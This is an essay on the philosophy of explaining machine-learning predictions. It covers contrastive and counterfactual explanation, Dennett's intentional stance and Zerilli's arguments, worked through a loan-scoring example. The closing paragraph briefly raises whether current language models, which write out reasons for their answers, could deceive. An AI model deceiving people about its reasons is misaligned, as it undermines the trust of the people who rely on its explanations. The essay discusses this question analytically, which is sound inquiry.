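When people ask why a hiring network rejected Nora and accepted Aron, they are asking for less than a full account of her rejection, because nothing the two candidates share can be the answer. *Contrastive* accounts of explanation treat "why P?" as short for "why P rather than Q?", where P is called the fact and Q the foil.

People can misunderstand each other when they have different foils in mind. A journalist reportedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, because that was where the money was. Miller (2018) recounts in *Contrastive Explanation* that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel pointed out that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

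### Lipton's difference condition

Much of the work on contrastive explanation in AI goes back to the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 paper, *Contrastive Explanation*. Lipton holds that we explain an event by citing its causes. We can know a cause without knowing what caused it, so a bank can explain a refusal by citing missed payments even if nobody knows why the applicant missed them.

Most events have many causes, and people who ask about the same event may need to know different ones. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may cite the drought, which explains why the famine came this year and not in other years. A World Health Organization official may cite the government's failure to store food, which explains why India had a famine when other countries did not.

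Under Lipton's *difference condition*, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones doesn't. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain the contrast. Lipton compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for a cause by comparing two cases alike except in one respect.

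David Lewis, who distinguished plain from contrastive why-questions in *Causal Explanation*, had proposed a different test, on which we should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton objects that this accepts too many causes as explanations. Suppose someone asks why the bank declined the applicant rather than C, who also has three missed payments. The applicant's missed payments pass Lewis's test because they helped cause the applicant's refusal and would have played no part in a refusal of C. They fail Lipton's test because C has the same number. Lipton's result is the right one, since C got the loan despite those missed payments.

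Lipton also thinks that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. By this standard, C is a much better comparison than A, who differs from the applicant on every feature. The output depends only on the three entries on the form, and C's form differs from the applicant's only in income, so income must have made the difference. This is an advantage with an opaque system, because anyone can get the answer from the two forms and their outputs without knowing the formula.

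A foil also makes a vague question specific. If we ask what would have been different had the bank not refused, there are too many possible answers: a higher income, fewer missed payments, a longer stay at the address, or some mixture. Lipton suggests that a foil holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common. Choosing C as the foil fixes the missed payments and the address.

Lipton lists several questions that the condition leaves open, including what makes one event the counterpart of another and what to cite when there are several differences, especially when some work against each other.

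### Comparing outcomes, people and times

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish four kinds of why-question, which Miller adopts. In the loan example they are:

- **Plain fact:** Why did the model decline the applicant?
- **Contrast between properties:** Why did it decline the applicant rather than approve them?
- **Contrast between objects:** Why did it decline the applicant but approve A?
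- **Contrast between times:** Why did it decline the applicant now, but approve them last year?

For the last question, suppose that a year ago the applicant had an income of 42, one missed payment and one year at the address. The applicant's score at that time was 4.2 − 0 + 0.2 − 4 = 0.4, which is an approval. The table splits the gap between each approved score and the applicant's −3.6.

| Compared with | Missed payments | Income | Years at address | Total gap |
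|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The applicant last year | 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 4 |

The missed payments are the largest part of the gap between the applicant and A, and the only difference big enough to change the decision by itself. If only the payment record changed to match A's, the applicant would score 0.4. With A's income and years at the address but still three missed payments, the score would be −1. In the comparison with C, the missed payments contribute nothing and income explains the whole gap. Both explanations of the refusal are true, but an applicant who hears only one could misunderstand what the bank cares about.

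The last row contains one of the cases that troubled Lipton, because the extra year at the address worked in the applicant's favour. This is easy to handle in the loan formula, which only adds up points. In a network where the effect of income depends on the payment record, there is no single correct way to divide the gap, though Shapley values are one attempt.

The contrast between properties adds little when a model has only two outputs. The model approves everyone it doesn't decline, so asking why it declined an applicant rather than approving them is the same as asking why it declined them. The answer is still that any of three changes would have flipped the output. With a third output, the answer can depend on the foil. Suppose the bank referred applicants with scores from −2 up to 0 to a loan officer. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored −1.6 and been referred,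 but approval would have required two fewer.

When a classifier has several possible labels, the foil (the alternative the questioner has in mind) can change which features are relevant. Miller imagines a system that labels a picture "crow". The bird's beak, feathers and wings help explain that label if there is no particular foil. They don't explain why the label wasn't "magpie", because magpies have them too, so an answer to that question needs to mention the magpie's white colouring.

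Miller warns against confusing a foil with the counterfactuals people use to test for causes. A foil is a different *outcome*, such as "approve", while a counterfactual cause is a different value of something that led to the outcome, such as one missed payment instead of three. The explanation "With one missed payment, you would have been approved" includes both.

Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every plain-fact question has a hidden foil. They argue that people often ask such questions out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world. A good answer then describes an unbroken chain of causes leading up to the fact. People typically ask contrastive questions when they had expected something else.

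### How people choose foils and causes

Miller's survey makes the stronger claim that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, not simply why P happened. In one experiment it cites, Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon showed people robots from different categories. Participants who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained why a robot belonged to its category concentrated on the features that separated one category from another. This is good evidence that people use contrasts when they explain a classification, but it doesn't show that they do so for every why-question, since a task about telling categories apart invites comparison.

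If the foil usually goes unstated, the person answering has to guess it. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people do this, using 15 short stories and 200 participants. In one story, Sally opens a window in a room that also has an air conditioner, and someone asks why. A quarter of the participants chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as "rather than turning on the air conditioning". The other three groups never saw the question. One judged what could happen next in each story, another which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third what could have happened instead.

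The chosen foils correlated most strongly with the answers about what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people work out what would have surprised the questioner given the outcome. For example, learning that Sally opened the window suggests that she was hot or wanted to help someone who was, which makes the air conditioner a more likely foil.

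Four language models were given the same task. Llama-3.1-70B chose the foil that people chose most often in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two small models did so in 6 and 5, when random guessing would get about 5. Newer models may do better, but software that is asked only "why was I declined?" could avoid guessing the foil by asking what the person had expected.

Miller also claims that people *select* which causes to cite, partly through contrast. If a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay, the oxygen in the air is a cause too, but people cite the cigarette. The philosopher Germund Hesslow argues that people do this because other barns contain oxygen and don't burn. The psychologist Denis Hilton uses the term *backgrounding* for leaving out an accepted cause because the foil shares it. Similarly, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people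 imagine how an accident might not have happened, they tend to undo whatever was unusual about it.

A bank can use this to choose among the three causes of the refusal. If most of its applicants have incomes near 40 and clean records, the missed payments stand out like the cigarette. But the choice depends on who else applies. If nearly everyone who applied had missed three payments, the bank might cite income instead to the same applicant with the same score.

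### Miller's formal model

Miller turns the difference condition into a definition, using the structural causal models of Halpern and Pearl. It treats two kinds of question separately. *Bi-factual* questions compare two things that both happened, such as the applicant's refusal and C's approval. A contrastive cause is then a pair of settings of the same variables, one from each case, such that:

1. The first setting is an actual cause of the fact, or part of one.
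2. The second is an actual cause of the other outcome, or part of one.
3. The two settings have no value in common.
4. The set of variables is as large as the other conditions allow.

A *counterfactual* question has the form "why P rather than Q?" and is about a single case. The definition is the same except that the second setting comes from a hypothetical case in which Q happens.

Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders. A bee has six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly also has six legs and five eyes, but it has no stinger and only two wings. All the bee's features are causes of the label "bee", since the program would no longer give that label if any of them changed. Only the stinger and the number of wings are contrastive causes, meaning that they explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly".

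For the applicant and C, the definition selects only the pair of incomes, 40 and 80. For the applicant and A, it selects both incomes and missed payments, because A would have been declined with an income of 20 or with three missed payments. It leaves out years at the address, which account for 0.6 of the 6.6 points between them. A would have been approved even with no years there, at a score of 6 − 0 + 0 − 4 = 2, so A's five years are not an actual cause of the approval. This omission seems acceptable in a short answer. But the definition also doesn't distinguish between income and missed payments, although one contributed twice as much as the other and would have changed the output on its own.

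The definition allows far too many answers for "decline rather than approve". The second half of a pair could be an income of 76, 77 or 90. Miller's informal description limits the answer to the fewest changes that would bring about the foil, but this gives no basis for preferring one change to another.

A contrastive explanation, unlike a contrastive cause, also has to tell people something they didn't know. In the simplest version, they know how the system works but are unsure of the facts of the case. An applicant, however, knows what is on the form but not the formula. Miller's more general version covers such people by allowing the explanation to also include a statement about the model, such as "each missed payment after the first lowers the score by two points".

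Miller admits that nobody can prove such a definition correct. It does satisfy a condition Hesslow had set for good explanations, that replacing the actual values with the foil's brings about the foil. If the applicant had A's income and payment record, the score would be 2.4.

When Miller wrote the paper, most programs that answered "why not?" questions only found a change that would produce the other output. Miller knew of none that compared two actual cases. Yet people want such comparisons. In one study Miller cites, some intensive-care clinicians using an AI system to help with diagnosis asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

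### Searching for the nearest different output

The main alternative to contrastive explanation, used by LIME and many other tools, is to explain a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a particular case. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare these simple models to Newtonian physics, which works well except for very small or very large things. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a loan applicant who doesn't may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues turn to contrastive explanations because of this problem.

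They give two reasons why such approximations fail. First, the effect of a feature can depend on how far it changes. A straight-line approximation around A would give missed payments no weight, because A has none and the first has no effect. Yet with three, A would have been refused the loan. Second, the tool needs something to compare the actual value with. To measure how much a salary contributed to a loan decision, the tool can't just remove the salary, because the model can't run without one. It has to substitute another salary, which is in effect an unstated foil, and it isn't clear which salary to use.

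A contrastive explanation makes an explicit comparison by showing what the model would have produced for a different input. It is exact because a computer can run that input through the real model. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that such explanations fit Miller's account of how people explain things to each other.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed a way to find such alternatives in 2017, under the name *counterfactual explanations*. If x is the original input, f is the model and T is the output the person wanted, the method looks for the input c that solves

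min over c, max over λ, of λ·(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

The first term measures how far the model's output for c is from the target, and d measures how far c is from the original input. λ is the weight on the first term. For any c that misses the target, the total grows without limit as λ increases, so the minimum has to be at an input that hits the target. The first term is zero there, which leaves only the distance to minimize, so the method finds the nearest input that gets the wanted output.

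The method suits features that vary continuously. If we set T at 0, the lowest score for an approval, and let the number of missed payments take any value, one solution is 1.2 missed payments. For a count like this, it is more sensible to allow only whole numbers and accept any score of 0 or more.

"Nearest" needs a definition, because the three features have no common unit. One option is to divide each change by a typical amount of variation in that feature and add up the results. Suppose the scales are 15 for income, 1 for missed payments and 6 for years:

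d = |change in income|/15 + |change in missed payments|/1 + |change in years|/6

The table compares this with a scale of 20 for income.

| Change that produces "approve" | Distance, income scale 15 | Distance, income scale 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments cut to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Income raised to 76 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Years at address raised to 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Missed payments cut to 2 and income raised to 56 | 2.07 | 1.8 |

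On the first scale, the nearest approved case differs from the applicant's only in the number of missed payments. On the second, it differs in income, alone or together with one missed payment. If the scales come from the spread of values among the bank's customers, the bank could give this applicant a different explanation just because it had taken on some richer customers, even though the formula, the applicant's form and the refusal were all the same.

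The way the changes are combined also matters. If we go back to a scale of 15 but use straight-line distance, which squares the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest approval has two missed payments, an income just under 50 and slightly more than five years at the address, so all three features change a little. Each of these statements about what would have led to an approval is true. The distance measure only determines which one the applicant hears, but if the applicant hears just one, that choice largely determines the explanation.

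### Objections to counterfactual explanations

One objection is that such explanations depend on assumptions the applicant can't see. An applicant who is told "With an income of 76, you would have been approved" may conclude that a better-paid job will bring a loan. It won't if the job means moving house, or if the bank changes its formula in the meantime. The applicant also may not be able to change the missed payments, because they have already happened. Defenders can reply that the sentence only explains a past output. This reply works as long as the bank doesn't present the sentence as advice.

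The reply does not address how to choose which change to report. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that explainers can pick explanations that discourage people from challenging a decision. A bank that didn't want to discuss why it counts years at an address could always truthfully mention the missed payments instead. Publishing the distance measure would help, as would letting applicants try out their own changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be this kind of conversation, in which people can also dispute whether the decision was justified.

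Another objection is that there are too many counterfactual explanations. With three missed payments, the applicant gets the loan whenever 0.1·income + 0.2·years reaches 8. An income of 76 with two years at the address is enough, as is 60 with ten years or 40 with twenty. If income and years can take any value, infinitely many combinations work, even if we keep only those where a smaller change to either feature would fail. A distance measure reduces the number, but it can leave ties, as with the income scale of 20, and it brings back the problem of who chooses the measure. A bank can give several very different alternatives, but the applicant can't tell from a list of examples what lies between them.

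For a small model, the bank can state the rule. The two terms must add up to 8 with three missed payments, 6 with two, and 4 with one or none. Räz observes that a global explanation like this makes individual counterfactuals superfluous, because they all follow from it. No one can give such an explanation for a deep network whose function is too complex to grasp, so the objection is strongest where counterfactual explanations are most needed.

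The third difficulty arises mainly with images. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly to see, so that a model changes its answer. Searching for the nearest input with a different output is close to a method for making one, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are related. For a scan labelled "tumour", the nearest scan labelled "no tumour" might differ only by faint noise. Such a pair meets Lipton's demand for similar histories almost perfectly, and the noise does explain why the labels differ. But a doctor learns nothing from it about why the model labelled the first scan "tumour".

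A common remedy is to look for an alternative that is likely to occur in the real world as well as close to the original. That would rule out strange noise and favour, say, a scan without the bright patch. However, it also hides the fact that noise alone can change the model's answer, which a hospital deciding whether to buy the system should want to know. Choosing between the two alternatives is another version of Watson's question of whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the world.

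### Whether every explanation has a foil

Räz accepts that contrastive explanations are useful but denies that all explanations are contrastive. If someone just asks why they got a certain prediction, and the model is simple and has few variables, a description of the whole function fully answers the question without needing a foil. A contrastivist could say that "rather than any other output" is implied, but a contrast with such a general foil doesn't exclude anything.

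Räz also counts some answers as partial explanations even though they don't answer a why-question. For example, an applicant may ask which data the bank used. If the bank answers "three missed payments" and the applicant has missed only one, the answer reveals an error in the data, and is probably the most useful thing the bank could have said.

Räz's more important point is that a contrast can leave out what needs explaining. Counterfactual explanations change the input and keep the model fixed, so they show applicants how they would have had to be different, but not whether the bank should have used a different model. Räz therefore wants contrasts between models and between sets of training data, as well as between inputs. For example, suppose the bank's old formula excused the first three missed payments. The applicant would have scored 4 − 0 + 0.4 − 4 = 0.4 under it. If they ask why the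 bank declined a form it would have approved a year earlier, the answer is the new rule, not anything on the form. Obermeyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their health-care study by training models that differed only in the label they learned to predict.

Miller's formal model can handle this case. In its most general version, the two things compared can come from different models, and the contrastive cause can include a difference between the models' equations. The theory of contrast therefore allows such comparisons, and the dispute over models is about what developers choose to compare. Räz's first point still holds, since Miller's definition doesn't apply to a question without a foil.

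### A form that other explanations can take

The difference condition requires only a feature that the fact depends on and the foil lacks. This feature need not be a cause, although Lipton and Miller both build contrast on causes and Lewis holds that particular events have no non-causal explanations. In Lange's example, one mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children and another succeeds with 24, because only 24 is divisible by 3. Similarly, more missed payments can turn an approval into a refusal, but a rise in income alone never can, because the formula subtracts points for missed payments and adds them for income. Buijsman, who denies that models have causes, could accept every number in the comparisons with A and C and call these relationships mathematical dependence.

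Mechanistic explanations can also be contrastive. The swap test of Geiger and colleagues moves an internal value from one case to another. This creates a contrast between objects in which the difference is inside the model rather than in the input.

Causal, mechanistic and mathematical explanations can all be contrastive, so contrast is better understood as a form they can take than as a rival to them. Some philosophers think it adds nothing. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about two facts taken together. Lipton replies that the two questions need different answers, and the loan example supports this. We would need the formula and everything on both forms to explain why the bank declined the applicant and also why it approved C, but we need only their incomes to explain why it treated them differently.

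## Explaining a prediction by beliefs, goals and reasons

People usually explain an action by what the person believed and wanted, and seldom describe mechanisms. A loan officer who turned the applicant down might say, "I thought the missed payments meant trouble, and I didn't want another bad loan." Philosophers call such explanations *intentional*, a technical term that applies to any state that is about something, such as a belief about a borrower, and not only to deliberate acts. Some philosophers would explain a machine's prediction in the same way, and think that the person affected often needs no other explanation.

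### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. There are three ways to go about it:

- From the *physical stance*, a person applies the laws of nature to the state of the hardware and traces the electricity through the machine until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it. The physical stance is mostly useful for breakdowns, since it takes no chess to predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.
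- From the *design stance*, a person relies on what the machine is built to do. Someone who had the program could follow its instructions by hand and reach the same move, provided that nothing in the machine was broken.
- From the *intentional stance*, a person treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then works out the best move.

The intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed, which the design stance does not. Its predictions can therefore fail when a program has a blind spot and makes a move that no sensible player would choose. Dennett thought this risk worth taking in 1971 because the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict. He regarded the choice of stance as practical, so the computer's opponent, the engineer who rewrites its program and the person who repairs it can each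 use a different one. He also did not mind whether people called the computer's states beliefs or an "information-store", since the predictions are the same.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system really is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation includes. This seems to count far too many things as believers. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by crediting it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing the belief and desire adds no predictive power.

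For an engineer who has the bank's formula, ascribing beliefs to the loan model is as pointless as ascribing them to the lectern, but it can help an applicant who has never seen the formula. The applicant might reason that a lender wants its money back, so the system will favour high incomes, clean payment records and long stays at one address. That is correct, but the same reasoning suggests that one missed payment looks worse than none, and the formula treats the two alike. The reasoning also can't settle whether three missed payments are too many for someone with an income of 40. By assuming the system is rational, the applicant can work out whether each feature raises or lowers the score but not by how much, and the refusal depended on the size of those effects.

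### An argument from practical reason

Dennett offered the intentional stance mainly as a way to predict. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan used it to set a standard for explanations in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They were responding to proposals that would require access to the inner workings of decision tools. Their argument runs as follows:

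1. People justify public decisions in the terms of *practical reason*, the kind of reasoning that justifies actions.
2. Those terms are intentional, because practical reasoning starts from beliefs and desires.
3. Decision tools support or replace practical reasoning.
4. The justification of a tool's decision should therefore take the same form.

In support of premise 1, Zerilli and colleagues compare official decisions with private ones, such as whether to buy a new car or a used one. The stakes differ, and so do the permitted reasons. A person may refuse to move to Auckland because they don't like it, but an official couldn't defend a decision that way. Both kinds of decision have the same structure, though, in which somebody weighs a few considerations, finds one or two decisive, and can state the result in a few sentences. Even a judge applying technical rules has to address the people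 in court in terms they could use themselves.

For premise 2 they give the example of Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a home. Those reasons are a good explanation, although they don't mention her brain. A list of her brain states would be a worse answer, and it would break the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include giving only as much information as the listener needs. Premise 3 rests on how institutions use the tools. Software now estimates which prisoners will reoffend and where a city should send its police, judgments that officials used to make by practical reasoning.

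The weak point of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion, because a tool can support practical reasoning without doing any. A doctor may prescribe a drug partly because a thermometer reads 39 degrees, but nobody explains the reading by the thermometer's beliefs. Likewise, the bank may refuse a loan because it wants to avoid defaults and believes that low scores predict them. This intentional explanation accounts for the bank's decision but not for the score. The argument is stronger where an institution has handed the whole decision to the system, because there is then no official whose reasons the applicant could ask for.

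The explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend are also less intentional than their conclusion suggests. They regard the weights given to different factors as a classic case of intentional reasoning, and they borrow four styles of explanation from Binns and colleagues, who illustrate them with car insurance. A driver might learn how much night driving raised the predicted risk, what share of drivers of the same age qualified for the cheapest tier, what happened to a similar customer, or how much less night driving would have qualified the driver for the cheapest tier. None of these mentions a belief or a desire, and the last is an ordinary counterfactual explanation. "The same form" therefore seems to mean the same level of detail, since it can't mean the same vocabulary.

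### From "the same form" to "often sufficient"

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli defends the more cautious claim that an explanation is often enough for assessing a decision if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do. It only has to give someone who knows about prudent lending or fair sentencing what they need to judge the decision, not show that the decision was right.

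The argument for brief explanations is based on an imaginary town council that bans tall buildings. Residents would learn much more from the two or three considerations that swayed most members, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities, than from scans of the members' brains taken in the days before the vote.

We can check whether the stated reasons were the real ones by using them to predict the system's outputs. If the missed payments led to the refusal, the same record should lead to a refusal again, and the explanation should also predict the output for people the system has never scored. Zerilli asks for accuracy well above chance, and no worse than officials achieve when they explain their own decisions, but grants that this standard may be impossible to quantify. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone who ran a perfect copy of the system could predict every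 output without knowing the reason for any of them.

The claim is much weaker in the later paper. The 2019 claim was that the justification of a tool's decision *should* take intentional form. The 2022 claim is that this form is often *sufficient*, and Zerilli adds that explanations with no mention of agents would presumably do as well if they were equally brief and predictive. A causal, mechanistic or contrastive explanation could meet both conditions. The later claim is easier to defend, but it limits how much an explanation of any kind has to contain and no longer favours beliefs and desires over the alternatives.

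Zerilli also describes cases in which people need a deeper explanation, at the level of the system's design. They need one when the brief explanation doesn't predict well, when engineers have to repair, control or improve the system, and when the system is so simple that its output hardly amounts to a decision. In the last case the deeper explanation is easy to give, because people can follow such systems anyway. A bank that used the loan formula, for example, could print it.

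The remaining case is a correlation that nobody understands. Sometimes further facts explain it. Pneumonia patients with asthma, for example, looked low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Zerilli concedes that when no such facts are known, even a rich account of the system may not help. This suggests that a deeper explanation of the design is the wrong remedy, because people lack knowledge of the world.

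### What a parole network would believe and want

Zerilli's main example is a neural network, described by Turgut Ozkan, that classifies offenders by their risk of reoffending. It takes 80 inputs and has three hidden layers, with 10, 40 and 4 neurons. In Zerilli's view, something in our interpretation of the network plays the part that beliefs play in our interpretation of a person, and that is enough to speak of the network's beliefs if doing so makes prediction easier. Zerilli doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs.

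On this reading, some of the network's beliefs come from its inputs, such as the offender's age at first arrest. Others are generalisations that training has stored in the weights, and the hard task for explainable AI is to find out what they are. Zerilli gives three deliberately crude examples:

- high risk if the offence is more serious than m and the offender is older than b, otherwise low risk;
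- high risk if the number of episodes is above n, otherwise low risk;
- low risk if the offender behaved well, otherwise high risk.

Let m be 8 on a ten-point scale and b be 21. Anyone can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will count as low risk, because all three rules agree. If the same person had behaved badly, the first two rules would still give "low" but the last would give "high", and the list of beliefs doesn't settle which prevails. To predict the output in such a mixed case, one also has to know how much each belief counts, and in a deep network that can vary from case to case.

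An incomplete list of the factors behind a decision may be enough to judge it. Zerilli imagines a tool that links high risk to Hispanic heritage and to having a sibling with a conviction for union picketing. A lawyer who knew only that much could challenge the score in court. Zerilli also cites evidence that two facts about an offender largely predict the output of COMPAS, an American risk-assessment tool with 137 variables.

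Desires are harder to attribute to the parole network than beliefs. A chess program keeps working towards a win whatever its opponent does, and a thermostat brings a room back to 22 degrees after someone opens a window. The parole network merely reproduces the pattern it learned. Saying that it wants to assign risk scores is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. Zerilli admits that such desires are trivial but argues that they still contribute to the explanation. We can't predict a parole officer's vote from the officer's beliefs about reoffending alone, because the officer may have a secret connection with the prisoner. We also need to know that the officer means to act on those beliefs. Zerilli thinks we can always take this for granted with a network.

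The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows that a system's goal can be far from trivial. A doctor taking the intentional stance would naturally have assumed that the goal was to find the sickest patients, but only the goal of finding the most expensive ones predicts the racial bias. The researchers learned of that goal from the training label, a fact about the system's design, whereas reasoning only from the goal it ought to have would have given the wrong answer.

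### Huskies, wolves and snow

The example that Zerilli calls a very pure case of intentional explanation comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with inputs from an early layer of one of Google's image networks. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

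The researchers then tested whether people could detect the flaw. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that had mattered most, and answered again.

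| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Zerilli reads the explanation as an argument: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow in it, so this is a wolf. Snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf, so the reason is bad, and anyone can see that without knowing more about the classifier.

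The experiment supports the claim that a brief explanation can be enough for judging a prediction, but less firmly than it appears to from the numbers. There was no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow simply because they looked at the pictures twice. The classifier was also bad by design, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept their trust in a good classifier after seeing such explanations. It doesn't support the intentional reading in particular, because LIME marked regions of a photograph and the students named a feature without needing to mention a belief.

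Even if we ascribe a belief, "snow indicates a wolf" is too specific, because a light background at the bottom had the same effect. Dennett raises this problem for the thermostat. It has no concept of heat, and if an engineer connected it to a water tank, it would control the water level just as well. At most it believes that something is too low. To address this, Dennett imagines a thermostat with more connections to the world. If it could also recognise shivering people, find out that it was in Winnipeg in December, and order fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would no longer work as the controller of a water tank, and we could say with more confidence that its beliefs were about heat.

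The loan model is at the simple end of this scale. The same arithmetic could sort racehorses if somebody relabelled its three fields. The second field is about missed payments only because the bank enters them there.

### Ascribing a belief to the loan model

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that its system treats two or more missed payments as a sign of default. This explanation is brief and easy to test. The table shows the results of testing it, and two longer versions, on the three people from the loan example and on a student with an income of 20, no missed payments and no years at the address. The student's score is 2 − 0 + 0 − 4 = −2, so the output is "decline".

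| Beliefs ascribed to the model | The applicant (decline) | A (approve) | C (approve) | The student (decline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments are a sign of default | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| The same, unless income is at least 80 | right | right | right | wrong |
| The same, and an income below 30 is also a sign of default | right | right | right | right |

The simple belief fails for C, just as the applicant's one-part mechanism did. Adding exceptions helps but makes the belief longer, and even the longest version can fail. Someone with an income of 25, no missed payments and ten years at the address scores 2.5 − 0 + 2 − 4 = 0.5 and gets the loan, although an income below 30 was supposed to be a bad sign. Adding more exceptions would eventually reproduce the formula.

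Zerilli's reply is that such beliefs may hold only near the case they explain. For this applicant, the line falls exactly at "two or more", as Strevens's trimming procedure showed. But then the bank has to state the range where the belief holds along with the belief. Otherwise, an applicant who hears about C could reasonably conclude that the bank had broken its own rule.

How well the simple belief predicts overall depends on who applies, even when the formula is the same. The belief would be right almost every time at a branch where nearly everyone earns about 40 thousand and moved in two years ago, but it would often be wrong at a branch with many rich customers and poor payment records.

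### Whether belief talk adds anything

The bank could have explained the refusal without mentioning belief: "At your income, and with two years at your address, two or more missed payments lead to a refusal." This version is about as short and predicts exactly the same outputs, so the intentional explanation looks like a causal one in more familiar words.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that an intentional explanation, one that cites beliefs and desires, is worth having when it unites behaviour that mechanical explanations don't. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but the fact that the animal wants food does. The loan model fails this test because one formula already covers everything it does.

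Explanations that cite goals fit systems that act over time better than they fit classifiers. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) gives the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. Most tools in explainable AI would cite relevant inputs, such as the fact that the pot was full of water and the hob was free. Someone learning to cook wants to hear that the cook is making carbonara, which requires boiled pasta, which requires boiling water. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an artificial agent that held many conversations over a day while a party gradually took shape. Without the goal of holding the party, little would connect the conversations or explain why the party came about. A classifier returns only one label for each case, so there is very little for a goal to connect.

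Explaining a prediction by beliefs does have one advantage for someone who wants to contest it, because beliefs can be false. If we say that a system takes snow as a sign of wolves, we attribute to it a claim about wolves, which people can dispute. "Snow raised the score" only describes the classifier and makes no such claim. But the bank could offer people the same advantage by stating the claim as its own, for example "We treat two or more missed payments as a sign of default." People can dispute that claim just as easily, and they know that the bank has to answer for it.

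### Explanations that predict well and are false

People are good at inventing respectable reasons after the fact, and an invented reason can fit the behaviour. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, teaching notes on Dennett, describes three individuals who behave alike. Mary is a person, Ruth is a copy of Mary's design, and Sally has a different design that simulates Mary's behaviour. The same beliefs and desires predict what all three do. If a belief is an inner state that produces behaviour, an explanation that cites those beliefs could be true of Mary but false of Sally.

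Dennett would say that it is true of all of them, because he takes beliefs to be real patterns in behaviour. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something objective if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. On this view, the two banks' systems have the same beliefs because they give identical scores, even though their formulas differ. That seems right for the applicant's purposes.

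Dennett's reply doesn't help when the explanation cites something the system never used. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, although race was not an input. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading to a degree but still valuable, because discrimination partly explains the correlation.

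Suppose almost all of the loan model's applicants under 25 have low incomes and have just moved. The explanation "The system distrusts young people" would then predict most of its answers to them. But a 22-year-old with C's income and record would get the loan if they had lived at the address for two years, and changing an applicant's age would never change the output, because the form doesn't ask for it. A false explanation can therefore pass every test on the usual applicants. Exposing it takes a real or constructed case in which youth and low income don't occur together. Zerilli requires explanations to predict the output for new inputs, but this catches the error only if the tester chooses inputs much as Woodward would, by varying one factor and holding the others fixed.

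### Beliefs and goals in language models

Zerilli's argument also assumes that machine-learning systems can't deceive because they are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. This assumption holds for the supervised classifiers Zerilli was writing about, since a formula that turns three numbers into a score has no means of deceiving anyone. It should be re-examined for the language models of 2026, which write out reasons for their own answers and carry out long tasks. Whether these models could deceive depends partly on whether they have beliefs and goals at all.

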